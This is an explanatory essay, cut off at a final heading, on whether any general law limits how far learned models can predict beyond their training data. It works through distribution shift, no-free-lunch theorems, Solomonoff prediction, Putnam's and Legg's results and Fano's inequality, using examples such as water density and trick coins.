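# Is there a general law limiting how far a learned model can predict beyond its training data?

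## What would a law of extrapolation have to say?

A learned model is a rule that a person or computer fits to examples rather than derives from first principles. Both a straight line fitted to laboratory measurements and a large language model are learned models. Such models tend to work well on cases like those in their training data, but people also want answers about other cases, such as a hotter climate or an untested drug. The question is whether a general law limits how far a learned model can predict beyond its training data, as the second law of thermodynamics limits every engine.

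At ordinary pressure, a millilitre of water has a mass of 0.962 grams at 95 °C and 0.997 grams at 25 °C. A straight line through those two points is a very small learned model. It predicts that density rises by about 0.0005 grams per millilitre for each degree of cooling. At 4 °C the line gives 1.008, and the true value is 1.000, so the error is under one percent. At 0 °C the line gives 1.010, but the water may have frozen by then. Ice has a density of 0.917, so the line would be ten percent too high. A curve fitted to more measurements would do better on cold liquid water but hardly any better on ice, because the densities of warm water contain no information about freezing.

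Researchers disagree about whether a law explains failures of this kind. In a 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, the Cambridge machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence compared the promise of superintelligence to that of a perpetual-motion machine. A footnote limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", the idea of runaway self-improvement. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini took nearly the opposite view in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). Critics often compare improving language models to building taller towers or better balloons, which will never reach the moon. Carlini replied that physics explains why towers and balloons fall short, and that "No such physical law exists for LLMs". He argued that critics instead keep proposing limits that models then exceed. One proposed limit was that a model's output could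 never be better than its training data, yet language models trained on the chess games of weak players learned to play better than anyone did in those games.

Carlini still expected something fundamental to get in the way eventually, but admitted to having no idea what. Lawrence conceded that the theory behind the perpetual-motion comparison is far from complete. So their positions are closer than they look. Lawrence has an analogy and the beginnings of a theory, and Carlini has a hunch, but neither has a bound that anyone could check against a particular model.

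### Three kinds of novelty

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples come. The test distribution is the distribution of the cases on which people later use or judge the model. Each has a support, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026) define this exactly in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, where a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. If the water measurements come evenly from the range between 25 and 95 °C, the support includes 60 °C but not 4 °C. Cases from any distribution other than the training distribution are out-of-distribution, and extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the training distribution's support.

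Sometimes only the frequencies of the inputs change, which is called covariate shift. For example, a laboratory measures mostly near 90 °C and later uses its model mostly near 30 °C. The relationship between temperature and density stays the same, and every input was already possible during training. The shift increases the error of a model that fits badly where it had little data, and more data from that range can reduce the error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. This example doesn't quite fit the definition, since an image of an unlit street at midnight may be impossible to capture during the day.

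At 4 °C the input is new, but the rule carries over because the substance is still liquid water. The same can be true of drug combinations. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study how to predict the response to several inputs at once from training data in which only one input is active at a time, such as responses to single drugs. They prove that the single-input data can determine the response to every combination within the ranges tested, provided the interactions have a particular form in which random noise acts inside the interaction term instead of being added to it. If two drugs interact in a way that doesn't fit this form, single-drug trials may not reveal it.

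Freezing is different again because it puts the model in a novel regime, where a mechanism matters that had no visible effect in the training data. A new mechanism can matter even when the inputs look familiar. If someone dissolves salt in the water at 50 °C, the temperature is still well inside the support, but the line now gives the wrong density. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept shift when the distribution of inputs stays the same but the rule from input to outcome changes.

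Training data cannot show whether an unfamiliar input follows the old rule or a new one. The training distribution determines the probability of an outcome given an input only where it gives that input some probability. Elsewhere, any values are consistent with the observations, and Chen and Xia prove that this makes averages over a test distribution that reaches outside the support arbitrary. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give the example of the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so modest measurement noise would be enough to hide the difference. At 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. Similarly, a table of measurements of warm water does not show that cold water follows the same rule and ice does not.

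### Where the data end

Measuring how far a new input lies from the training inputs, without considering mechanisms, is easy when each case has a single input. For example, 4 °C is 21 degrees below the coldest reading. When each case has hundreds of inputs, it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as outside the training data.

Extrapolation is commonly defined as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition and cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point from the same ball almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than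 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, and almost surely falls outside if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, the threshold is about eleven trillion points. It is this high because the volume of a high-dimensional shape is concentrated near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63 percent of the volume lies in the outermost one percent of the radius.

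The same is largely true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues passed standard image collections through a pretrained neural network and kept 30 of its 512 output features, chosen at random. Of the test images, 14 percent fell inside the hull for handwritten digits, one percent for the large ImageNet collection and none for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. Networks still classify such test images well. The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so even those outside the hull lie within the distribution's support. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to performance, and that part of their argument has held up.

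Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the rest. That study took the last hidden layer of several trained image classifiers, 128 numbers per image, and compressed it with a second network. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers about half did, so the study could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image, and distance predicted errors better. Distance therefore matters, but it is measured in a space that the network learned during training, and a different network would learn a different space. That space is also unreliable for detecting novel inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained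 on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the few features that separate the two animals.

Human judgement of what is new is no more reliable. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by removing whole groups of materials from the training data, such as every compound that contains a given element. The best model still explained over 95 percent of the variation in formation energy in 85 percent of the leave-one-element-out tests, with hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen among the exceptions. In most of the 700 tests, the models' representations of the "new" materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the hard cases, more training data improved predictions little and sometimes made them worse.

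A model can still predict well when the distance between its training and test data is both real and large. Mathematicians often measure the gap between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If each of *d* inputs ranges over an interval that is longer by a small amount δ at test time, this gap grows like δ√*d*, so small changes in many inputs can add up to a large gap. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) reports a test across such large gaps, using a network trained on a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. The error still shrank steadily as training data increased, because the function is very smooth.

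The direction of extrapolation matters as well. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) distinguishes between going further along the lines on which the data lie and leaving those lines, which he calls hyperpolation. All the water measurements come from ordinary pressure, so predicting how water behaves in the deep ocean is hyperpolation, even at a familiar temperature. Ord argues that hyperpolation can succeed when the data are a slice of a simpler whole. For example, the curve √(*x*² + 1) is a slice through a cone, and someone who recognises the cone can predict the rest of it.

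Extremes pose a further difficulty for statisticians, because a flood can come from the same distribution as the training data and still be larger than every flood in that data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) therefore gives two definitions of extrapolation, one based on the support of the distribution and one based on the range of the sample. Any definition is hard to apply to language models because their training text covers so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore uses a toy model trained on children's stories free of spelling mistakes, so that a typo would certainly be new to it.

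One option is to define the boundary of a model's domain by results. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, acknowledges that whether a task was interpolation or extrapolation "is judged only after application". If the model does well, the case counts as inside its domain. This is a reasonable working habit for chemists, but it would be useless as the basis of a law, because "models fail outside their domain" would then be true by definition.

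### Four tests

The second law of thermodynamics sets a high standard. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 percent, of the heat into work. This limit applies to every engine, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone can measure the two temperatures beforehand, and a single engine that reached 45 percent between those temperatures would refute the law. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, is the same kind of law. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits erased per joule at room temperature.

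A candidate law of extrapolation should then face four questions.

1. Does it hold for all learners, from a straight line to a neural network to a human scientist?
2. Which assumptions does it need, and can anyone check them without data from the new conditions?
3. Does it give a number?
4. Does it forbid anything that would otherwise seem possible?

The second question is likely to be the hardest. Engelke and colleagues note that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs an assumption about how nature behaves there, and such an assumption is hard to check without observations from it. The second law of thermodynamics also has assumptions, but an engineer can check them with a thermometer before switching the engine on.

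Two simple candidates illustrate the questions. "Learned models fail outside their training data" would rule out a great deal, but the wing formula refutes it. "No learner can predict what its data and assumptions leave open" is true of every learner, but it gives no number and rules out nothing that anyone expected. The no-free-lunch theorem, a much-cited candidate, covers all learners, but only on average over every conceivable rule.

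### Bits and coins

Information might work as the measurable quantity if distance does not. In information theory, entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it equals the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

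Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty when one learns something else. Suppose someone flips a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If the caller is always right, the call gives one bit of information about the coin. If the caller is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the call gives 0.53 bits, and if the caller guesses at random, it gives none.

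Now suppose a factory makes trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, and packs them in pairs. A player may flip coin A as many times as they like and must then predict coin B. If the factory packs matching pairs, one flip of A gives one bit of information about B, and the prediction is certain. If it pairs the coins at random, any number of flips of A gives zero bits about B, and no learner can beat an even chance. This numerical limit applies to every learner, but the number depends on how the factory pairs the coins, which the player can't learn from flipping A.

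## Can any learning method be guaranteed to work on new cases?

David Hume raised a more general version of the coin player's problem in the eighteenth century by asking what reason anyone has to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. The sun has risen every day so far, but that is evidence about tomorrow only if the future resembles the past. The evidence for that resemblance also comes from the past, so the argument is circular.

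In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem is worse than this. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines an object as "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits both descriptions, "green" and "grue". The same observations therefore support predicting that emeralds will be green in 2031 and predicting that they will be blue, and assuming that the future resembles the past does not settle which prediction is right.

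Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on the language. English speakers have to mention a date to define grue. But let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so green would seem contrived to them.

Aaronson and colleagues give a modern example in which a neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network could learn to name the animal correctly whatever the pixel's color, or to name it correctly when the pixel is red and swap the names when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent them about equally easily. Aaronson and colleagues prefer rules that depend on fewer features and prove a theorem on that basis, but someone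 first has to decide what counts as a feature.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert formalized the problem in 1996 with his no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

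Suppose a learner has tasted five of the eight kinds. The other three can still be labeled in 2³, or eight, ways. Whatever the learner predicts for those three, one of the eight labelings makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right and one makes none right. That is 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50 percent. The count is the same for any five kinds and any labels they have, so every learner, including one that guesses by flipping a coin, averages 50 percent on unseen kinds across the 256 rules.

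Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, researchers often choose between models by testing them on held-back data, and on this view they would be just as justified in choosing the model that did worst.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives all 256 rules equal weight, which is the same as choosing each label by a separate flip of a fair coin. The five known labels then give no information about the other three, just like the coins that the factory pairs at random. Critics pointed out in the 1990s that the theorem therefore describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Wolpert replied that anyone who believes learning is possible must justify that belief, and that as many unequal weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting weightings this way assumes equal weights again, this time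 over the weightings themselves. They also see no reason to think that any probability distribution governs which learning problems arise, let alone an equal one. They place the burden of proof on Wolpert, which seems right.

Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a more useful formula that expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, the sum you get by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Each list has one entry for every possible rule. Roughly, one list describes which rules the learner favours, and the other describes which rules are likely to be true. A learner does well when the lists match, and the data alone cannot guarantee that they do.

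Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker statement that needs no weighting. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For some rule, its expected error is then at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well, and that bias will be wrong for some problems.

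Many standard algorithms take a second input, a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules the learner may choose from. Suppose the user of the oatmeal learner specifies that exactly one feature decides the taste. Only six rules remain, since any of the three features could matter in either direction. Any two of these rules agree on at most four kinds of bowl, so tasting five kinds always leaves only one rule that fits, and the learner is guaranteed to get all three unseen kinds right. The guarantee fails if taste depends on two features, and the five bowls may not reveal that it does.

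### Simple worlds

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reply to Wolpert with evidence about real data. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. Most strings have no such shortcut. At most 2 in every 2ᵏ strings of a given length have a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string, so fewer than two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Giving all labelings equal weight therefore puts almost all the weight on labels with no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

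Real labels are different from random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random. They also found that networks favour simple patterns even in data very different from what they were designed for. Networks built for photographs could learn from tables of advertising clicks and airline delays. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even language models with random, untrained weights had some of this tendency.

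Simplicity also supports a numerical guarantee when new cases come from the training distribution. Suppose a rule that can be described in 1,000 bits is fitted to 100,000 independent examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound under which the rule's error on new cases will, with 99 percent probability, be at most six percentage points above its training error. This holds whatever the true rule is, though no 1,000-bit rule will fit random labels well.

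This explains well why machine learning works, but it is a weaker reason to trust extrapolation. The evidence comes from datasets already collected, and expecting the next one to be simple is the kind of inference Hume questioned. Assuming simplicity also does little to rule out a change of rule. In a language with a word for green, a description of grue is longer only by a date, which takes perhaps 20 bits.

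### Solomonoff's predictor

The strongest positive result comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. The predictor receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and before each symbol it estimates the probability that the symbol will be a one.

1. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and consider every program that prints zeros and ones.
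2. Give each program of length *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin *L* times.
3. After each new symbol, discard every program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a one next, and compare this with the weights of those that print a zero.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) explains how Solomonoff's method avoids the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert gave all outputs equal weight, whereas Solomonoff weighted each output by the chance that a computer would produce it when given random bits as its program. Regular outputs get more weight because they have short programs, and random bits are far more likely to form a given short program than a given long one.

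Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state Solomonoff's bound exactly. The true source may be any process, random or not, whose probabilities a computer could calculate. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, square it, and average over everything that the source might have produced. Let *M* be the predictor's probability, μ the true one and *K*(μ) the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. Then, over an infinite number of steps,

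Σ E[(*M* − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ).

For a 1,000-bit source, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. A probability that is wrong by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the predictor can expect to make at most about 1,400 errors of that size, however long the sequence is. For errors of 0.1, the limit is about 35,000.

The bound holds because the true source is among the candidates, with a weight of at least 2 to the power −*K*(μ). The mixture therefore always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that the true source gives it. Bad predictions shrink the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true source's, but for a 1,000-bit source that ratio can halve only 1,000 times.

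The limit on total squared error doesn't require the future to look like the past, because the source is a program for the whole sequence, including any changes of regime. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a source that prints *l* zeros and then ones forever. After *l* zeros, the predictor gives the switch a probability of at most about 2 to the power −*K*(*l*), so it will almost certainly fail to predict it. But the source is simple. If its program takes 40 bits, the total squared error, including the error at the switch, is at most 14. A source with ten regimes, each needing 20 bits for its starting time and 80 bits for its rule, takes 1,000 bits, which gives a limit of 347.

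Hutter concludes from this that if the sun has risen on *n* days in a row, the predictor's probability that it will fail to rise the next day is 2 to the power −*K*(*n*), up to a constant factor. For most values of *n* this is less than about 1/*n*. It is higher when *n* has a short description, so the predictor assigns more probability to a break after 2²⁰ (1,048,576) days than to a break after most numbers of days of similar size. The same reasoning applies to grue. A switch on the first day of a decade is more probable than one on an arbitrary date, but both are improbable compared with no switch.

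### Gaps in the bound

The bound does not limit when the errors occur, and Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations, it gives no guarantee about the next one. For someone with a model of warm water, the next prediction may be the only one that matters. The bound also assumes that the predictor keeps receiving the right answers and can recover from its mistakes. A model trained once and then used in new conditions may get no corrections.

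Chernov and colleagues improve the bound on errors made after the predictor has seen some data. Suppose a source repeats one complicated picture forever. A random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about six million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors, although any sensible method would expect the same picture again after seeing it once or twice. Their version replaces the complexity of the source with the complexity that remains once the data are known, plus a term for the length of the data. For the repeated picture, the new bound is only a small constant. This version is closer to what a law of extrapolation would need, because it depends on how much the data leave out about the source, but nobody can calculate that amount without already knowing the source.

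Nobody can run the predictor either, because it is uncomputable. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate the predictions, but Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) shows that a longer calculation need not give a better approximation at any particular stage. There is also no general way to compute the Kolmogorov complexity in the bound. A working program for the source would give an upper limit on it, but anyone who had that program would have little need for the predictor.

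The weights also depend on the programming language. If a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, the weight of a hypothesis can differ between them by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰. The difference adds only about 35 to the bound on total error, which hardly matters over an infinite sequence. But Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. Goodman's objection still applies, since someone could design a language in which grue has the shorter program. Hutter proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short.

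*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the two usual answers from defenders of Solomonoff's method are incompatible. They say that computers can approximate his predictor, and that predictors based on different languages eventually agree, but different computable approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of language and time limit. Calling a large neural network an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor therefore gives no reason to trust it.

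The final assumption is that the source is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable sources include essentially any conceivable natural environment. That may be true, but Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate.

Sterkenburg describes a guarantee that compares a weighted mixture of forecasters with the individual forecasters in it, and that holds for every sequence, computable or not. Suppose 1,024 forecasters start with equal weights, and a forecast that gave probability *p* to the actual outcome loses −log₂ *p* bits. After any number of forecasts and any changes of regime, the mixture's total loss is at most ten bits more than that of the best forecaster. Ordinary computers can run this method, and anyone can check the result. But the guarantee only ensures that the mixture does nearly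 as well as the best forecaster in the pool, so if all 1,024 give a low probability to water freezing, the mixture will too.

### The price of universality

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable method can be as universal as Solomonoff's. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. Putnam argued that such rules should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and that a computer should be able to follow them. He then showed that no set of rules can meet both requirements.

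For any given predictor, the proof builds a sequence that the predictor never learns to predict. Each step runs the predictor on the sequence so far, then adds a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can carry out these steps because it can run the predictor, so the sequence is computable.

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The construction produces the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A better predictor would recognise the alternation, but the same construction would produce a different sequence to defeat it. Sterkenburg shows that relaxing the requirement of computability doesn't help, because versions of the argument work at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

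In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how complex a good predictor has to be. He allows unlimited data and computing time, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. A program can generate Putnam's sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more.

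Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above *n* is enough. Such a predictor stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then follows one that matches the sequence so far. The number takes about *n* bits to store, and the designer has to build it in because no general method can compute it. Legg proves that beyond a certain complexity, there are powerful predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

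This result limits the range of sequences a predictor can learn, but individual sequences within that range can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero will learn any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if it begins with a billion random digits. For a neural network, the relevant complexity is that of the program that trains it, since the weights come from the data. A training program of 100 kilobytes, including everything it relies on, has a complexity of at most 800,000 bits, so by Legg's theorem it will fail to learn some sequences much more complex than that. This limit probably rarely matters in practice, because the sequences in the proof come from a source that runs a copy of the learner and does the opposite of what it predicts. A rival trader with a copy of the program might do this, but the weather doesn't.

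In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) later found a limit that does not depend on computation. He starts from the fact that anything that makes predictions is part of the universe it makes predictions about. He considers all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history, a device has a setup, which includes the question it is considering, and answers yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, it has a setup that always leads it to answer yes when the quantity has that value and no when it does not.

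No device can infer the opposite of its own answer, because it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. For example, an engineer could wire a lamp to turn on if the device answers no to the question "Will the lamp be on?" and to stay off if it answers yes. Either answer will be wrong, even if the device has full information about how the lamp works.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, stresses that these limits depend little on physics. They would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices more powerful than any possible computer. He presents them as a limited refutation of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who claimed that sufficient knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. The limits have little to do with learning, however, because more training data would not help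 with the lamp, and whether a pond freezes does not depend on what anyone predicts.

### Results of the four tests

| Result | Does it hold for all learners? | What does it assume, and can anyone check? | Does it give a number? | What does it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem | Yes, if they use only data | All rules are equally likely, which nothing supports | 50 percent on unseen cases | Any average advantage of one learner over another |
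| The weaker version of Sterkenburg and Grünwald | Yes, if they use only data | Nothing about which rules are likely | In some versions, such as an error of a quarter | A learner that succeeds wherever some other learner could |
| Solomonoff's bound | No, only for one uncomputable predictor | The source is computable, which is hard to check | 0.347 times a complexity that nobody can compute in general | An unlimited total of squared errors by that predictor |
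| Putnam's argument | Yes, if they are computable | Nothing about nature | At most an even chance for each symbol of one sequence | A computable method that learns every computable pattern |
| Legg's theorem | Yes, if they are computable | Nothing about nature | A minimum complexity, up to an unknown constant | A simple method that learns everything up to a high complexity |
| Wolpert's inference devices | Yes, including human scientists | The device is part of the universe | No | A device that can correctly infer everything about its universe |

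Several of these results are as general as the second law of thermodynamics, and together they show that no method can be guaranteed to succeed on new cases without assumptions. But none of them measures how far the new conditions are from the training data. In the oatmeal example, an unseen bowl that differs from a familiar one in a single feature is as unpredictable as one that differs in all three. In Solomonoff's bound, a switch after 1,048,576 steps can add fewer bits than a switch after some irregular number half as large. Putnam's sequence can defeat its predictor from the first symbol onwards.

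## How much can training data reveal about an unseen regime?

The player with the randomly paired trick coins could do no better than an even chance, because coin A gave no information about coin B. The same reasoning applies to every learner and leads to the most general candidate for a law of extrapolation.

Call the unknown outcome *V*, the training data *D* and the learner's prediction *P*. The learner works out *P* from *D*, perhaps with the help of random numbers, and has no other contact with *V*. Now count in two ways how much *D* and *P* together reveal about *V*. Someone who already has *D* learns nothing more from *P*, so the total is the mutual information between *V* and *D*, written I(*V*; *D*). Someone who starts with *P* has I(*V*; *P*), and adding *D* can only increase it. Therefore

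I(*V*; *P*) ≤ I(*V*; *D*).

This is the data processing inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses it as the usual first step in proving that a task is impossible, because the right-hand side does not depend on the algorithm.

However, a model's designer usually knows things that aren't in the data. An engineer who knows that water freezes can build freezing into a model of warm water. If *A* stands for these built-in assumptions, the limit becomes I(*V*; *A*) + I(*V*; *D* | *A*), which is the information about *V* in the assumptions plus whatever the data add. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, which is mainly about how much energy learning uses, has a similar formula for a learner that starts with some knowledge. It also covers learners that choose their own data, in which case their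 earlier knowledge affects what the data contain.

The inequality allows a model to be better than the examples it learned from. Suppose three callers report independently on the same hidden coin, and each is right 90 percent of the time. A majority vote is right 97 percent of the time, more often than any single caller. The inequality allows this because its limit depends on all three calls together. The same kind of averaging may explain Carlini's example of chess models that outplay the weak players whose games they learned from.

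### A minimum error rate

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Suppose the outcome is one of *M* equally likely possibilities and the data contain *I* bits about it. After a prediction, at least log₂ *M* − *I* bits of uncertainty remain. Someone could remove them by first asking whether the prediction is right, which is worth at most one bit. Only if it is wrong do they need to ask which other outcome is true, which takes at most log₂ *M* bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + (error rate) × log₂ *M*, and rearranging gives

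error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *M*.

Suppose a chemist divides the possible densities of a frozen liquid into 16 equally likely ranges, so identifying the correct one takes four bits of information. If measurements of the warm liquid give one bit about which range is correct, any method will pick the wrong range at least 1 − 2/4 = 50 percent of the time. Without rounding, Fano's inequality raises this minimum to 51 percent.

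The actual error can be much higher than the minimum, depending on what information the one bit contains. Data that indicate the right range 49 percent of the time, and otherwise one of the other 15 at random, give about one bit, and the resulting error of 51 percent is close to the minimum. Data that only show whether the density is in the upper or lower eight ranges also give one bit, but the best guess is then wrong seven times in eight.

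With only two outcomes, the simple formula gives a negative minimum error, which is useless, but the exact version still works. With 0.53 bits of information about a fair coin, the minimum error is 10 percent, which is how often the caller with that much information was wrong. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for approximate predictions. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes and one bit of information, an exact prediction is wrong at least 80 percent of the time. If a prediction counts as right whenever the truth is among the 16 values nearest to it, the minimum error falls to 67 percent.

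### Which worlds are possible?

The data alone don't determine *I*, because mutual information is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities, and the data come from only one of them. Suppose two chemists hold different beliefs that fit the same table of warm-water measurements equally well. One believes that the behaviour of a warm liquid determines the density of its solid form. For this chemist, the table gives all four bits, and Fano's inequality sets no minimum error. The other believes that the two are unrelated, so the table gives zero bits and the minimum error is 15/16, or 94 percent.

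The coin player could settle such a question by opening more packs from the same factory. A chemist could freeze a hundred other liquids and see how well their behaviour when warm predicts their density when solid. That would be evidence, but it assumes that water is a typical liquid. Water expands by about nine percent when it freezes, whereas most liquids shrink. Other new regimes may have no comparable cases.

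*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* accepts that complex real-world domains may have no single objective set of possible environments, so it makes the choice of set part of a test's rules instead of inferring it from data. This is fine for comparing two AI systems on the same test, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how far to trust a prediction.

Scarlett and Cevher mostly avoid assigning probabilities to possible worlds by using the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over a stated class of problems. They pick a few worlds that are hard to distinguish using the data but need different answers. The worst-case error must be at least as large as the average error over these worlds, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that average. This doesn't require anyone to judge how likely each world is, but someone still has to decide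 which worlds are possible. If the list includes a world where the liquid freezes at −10 °C and a world where it doesn't, and warm measurements look the same in both, the worst-case probability of error is at least 50 percent. If one of these worlds is removed, the minimum may drop to zero.

The inequality holds for all learners and rules out a great deal, but calculating a numerical limit requires an assumption about the unseen regime.

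### Diminishing returns from a longer record

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, calculated how much a longer record can help prediction. They define predictive information as the mutual information between the past of a series of observations and its future. For a source with *K* unknown parameters, it grows as about (*K*/2) log₂ *N* bits, where *N* is the number of observations. The growth is logarithmic because the error in each estimated parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so doubling the data adds half a bit of precision per parameter.

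With ten parameters, a thousand observations give about 50 bits of information useful for prediction, and a million give about 100. If each observation has an entropy of ten bits, the useful share of the data falls from 0.5 percent to 0.001 percent. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns.

A few bits can still be enough for perfect prediction. A signal that repeats every 24 hours and is sampled hourly has 24 possible starting points, so 4.6 bits are enough to predict it forever. No fixed number of parameters can describe some other sources, such as a curve known only to be smooth. Their predictive information grows faster, as a power of *N*, and Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language is one of these sources.

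All of these results assume that the source never changes. In the usual models of learning, as Bialek and colleagues put it, the underlying rule "is valid forever". They also simulated a source that does change, a chain of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, in which the strength of the interaction between neighbours took a new random value every 400,000 spins. An observer can learn the current strength from the spins, but this doesn't help predict the spins after the next change, because the new strength is independent of the old one.

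Training data also give no information about a parameter that has no visible effect in them, unless it is linked to parameters that do. Suppose ten parameters describe liquid water and an eleventh, not linked to them, matters only for ice. A million readings from liquid water would give about 100 bits of information about the first ten parameters and none about the eleventh.

### Three frames of a falling apple

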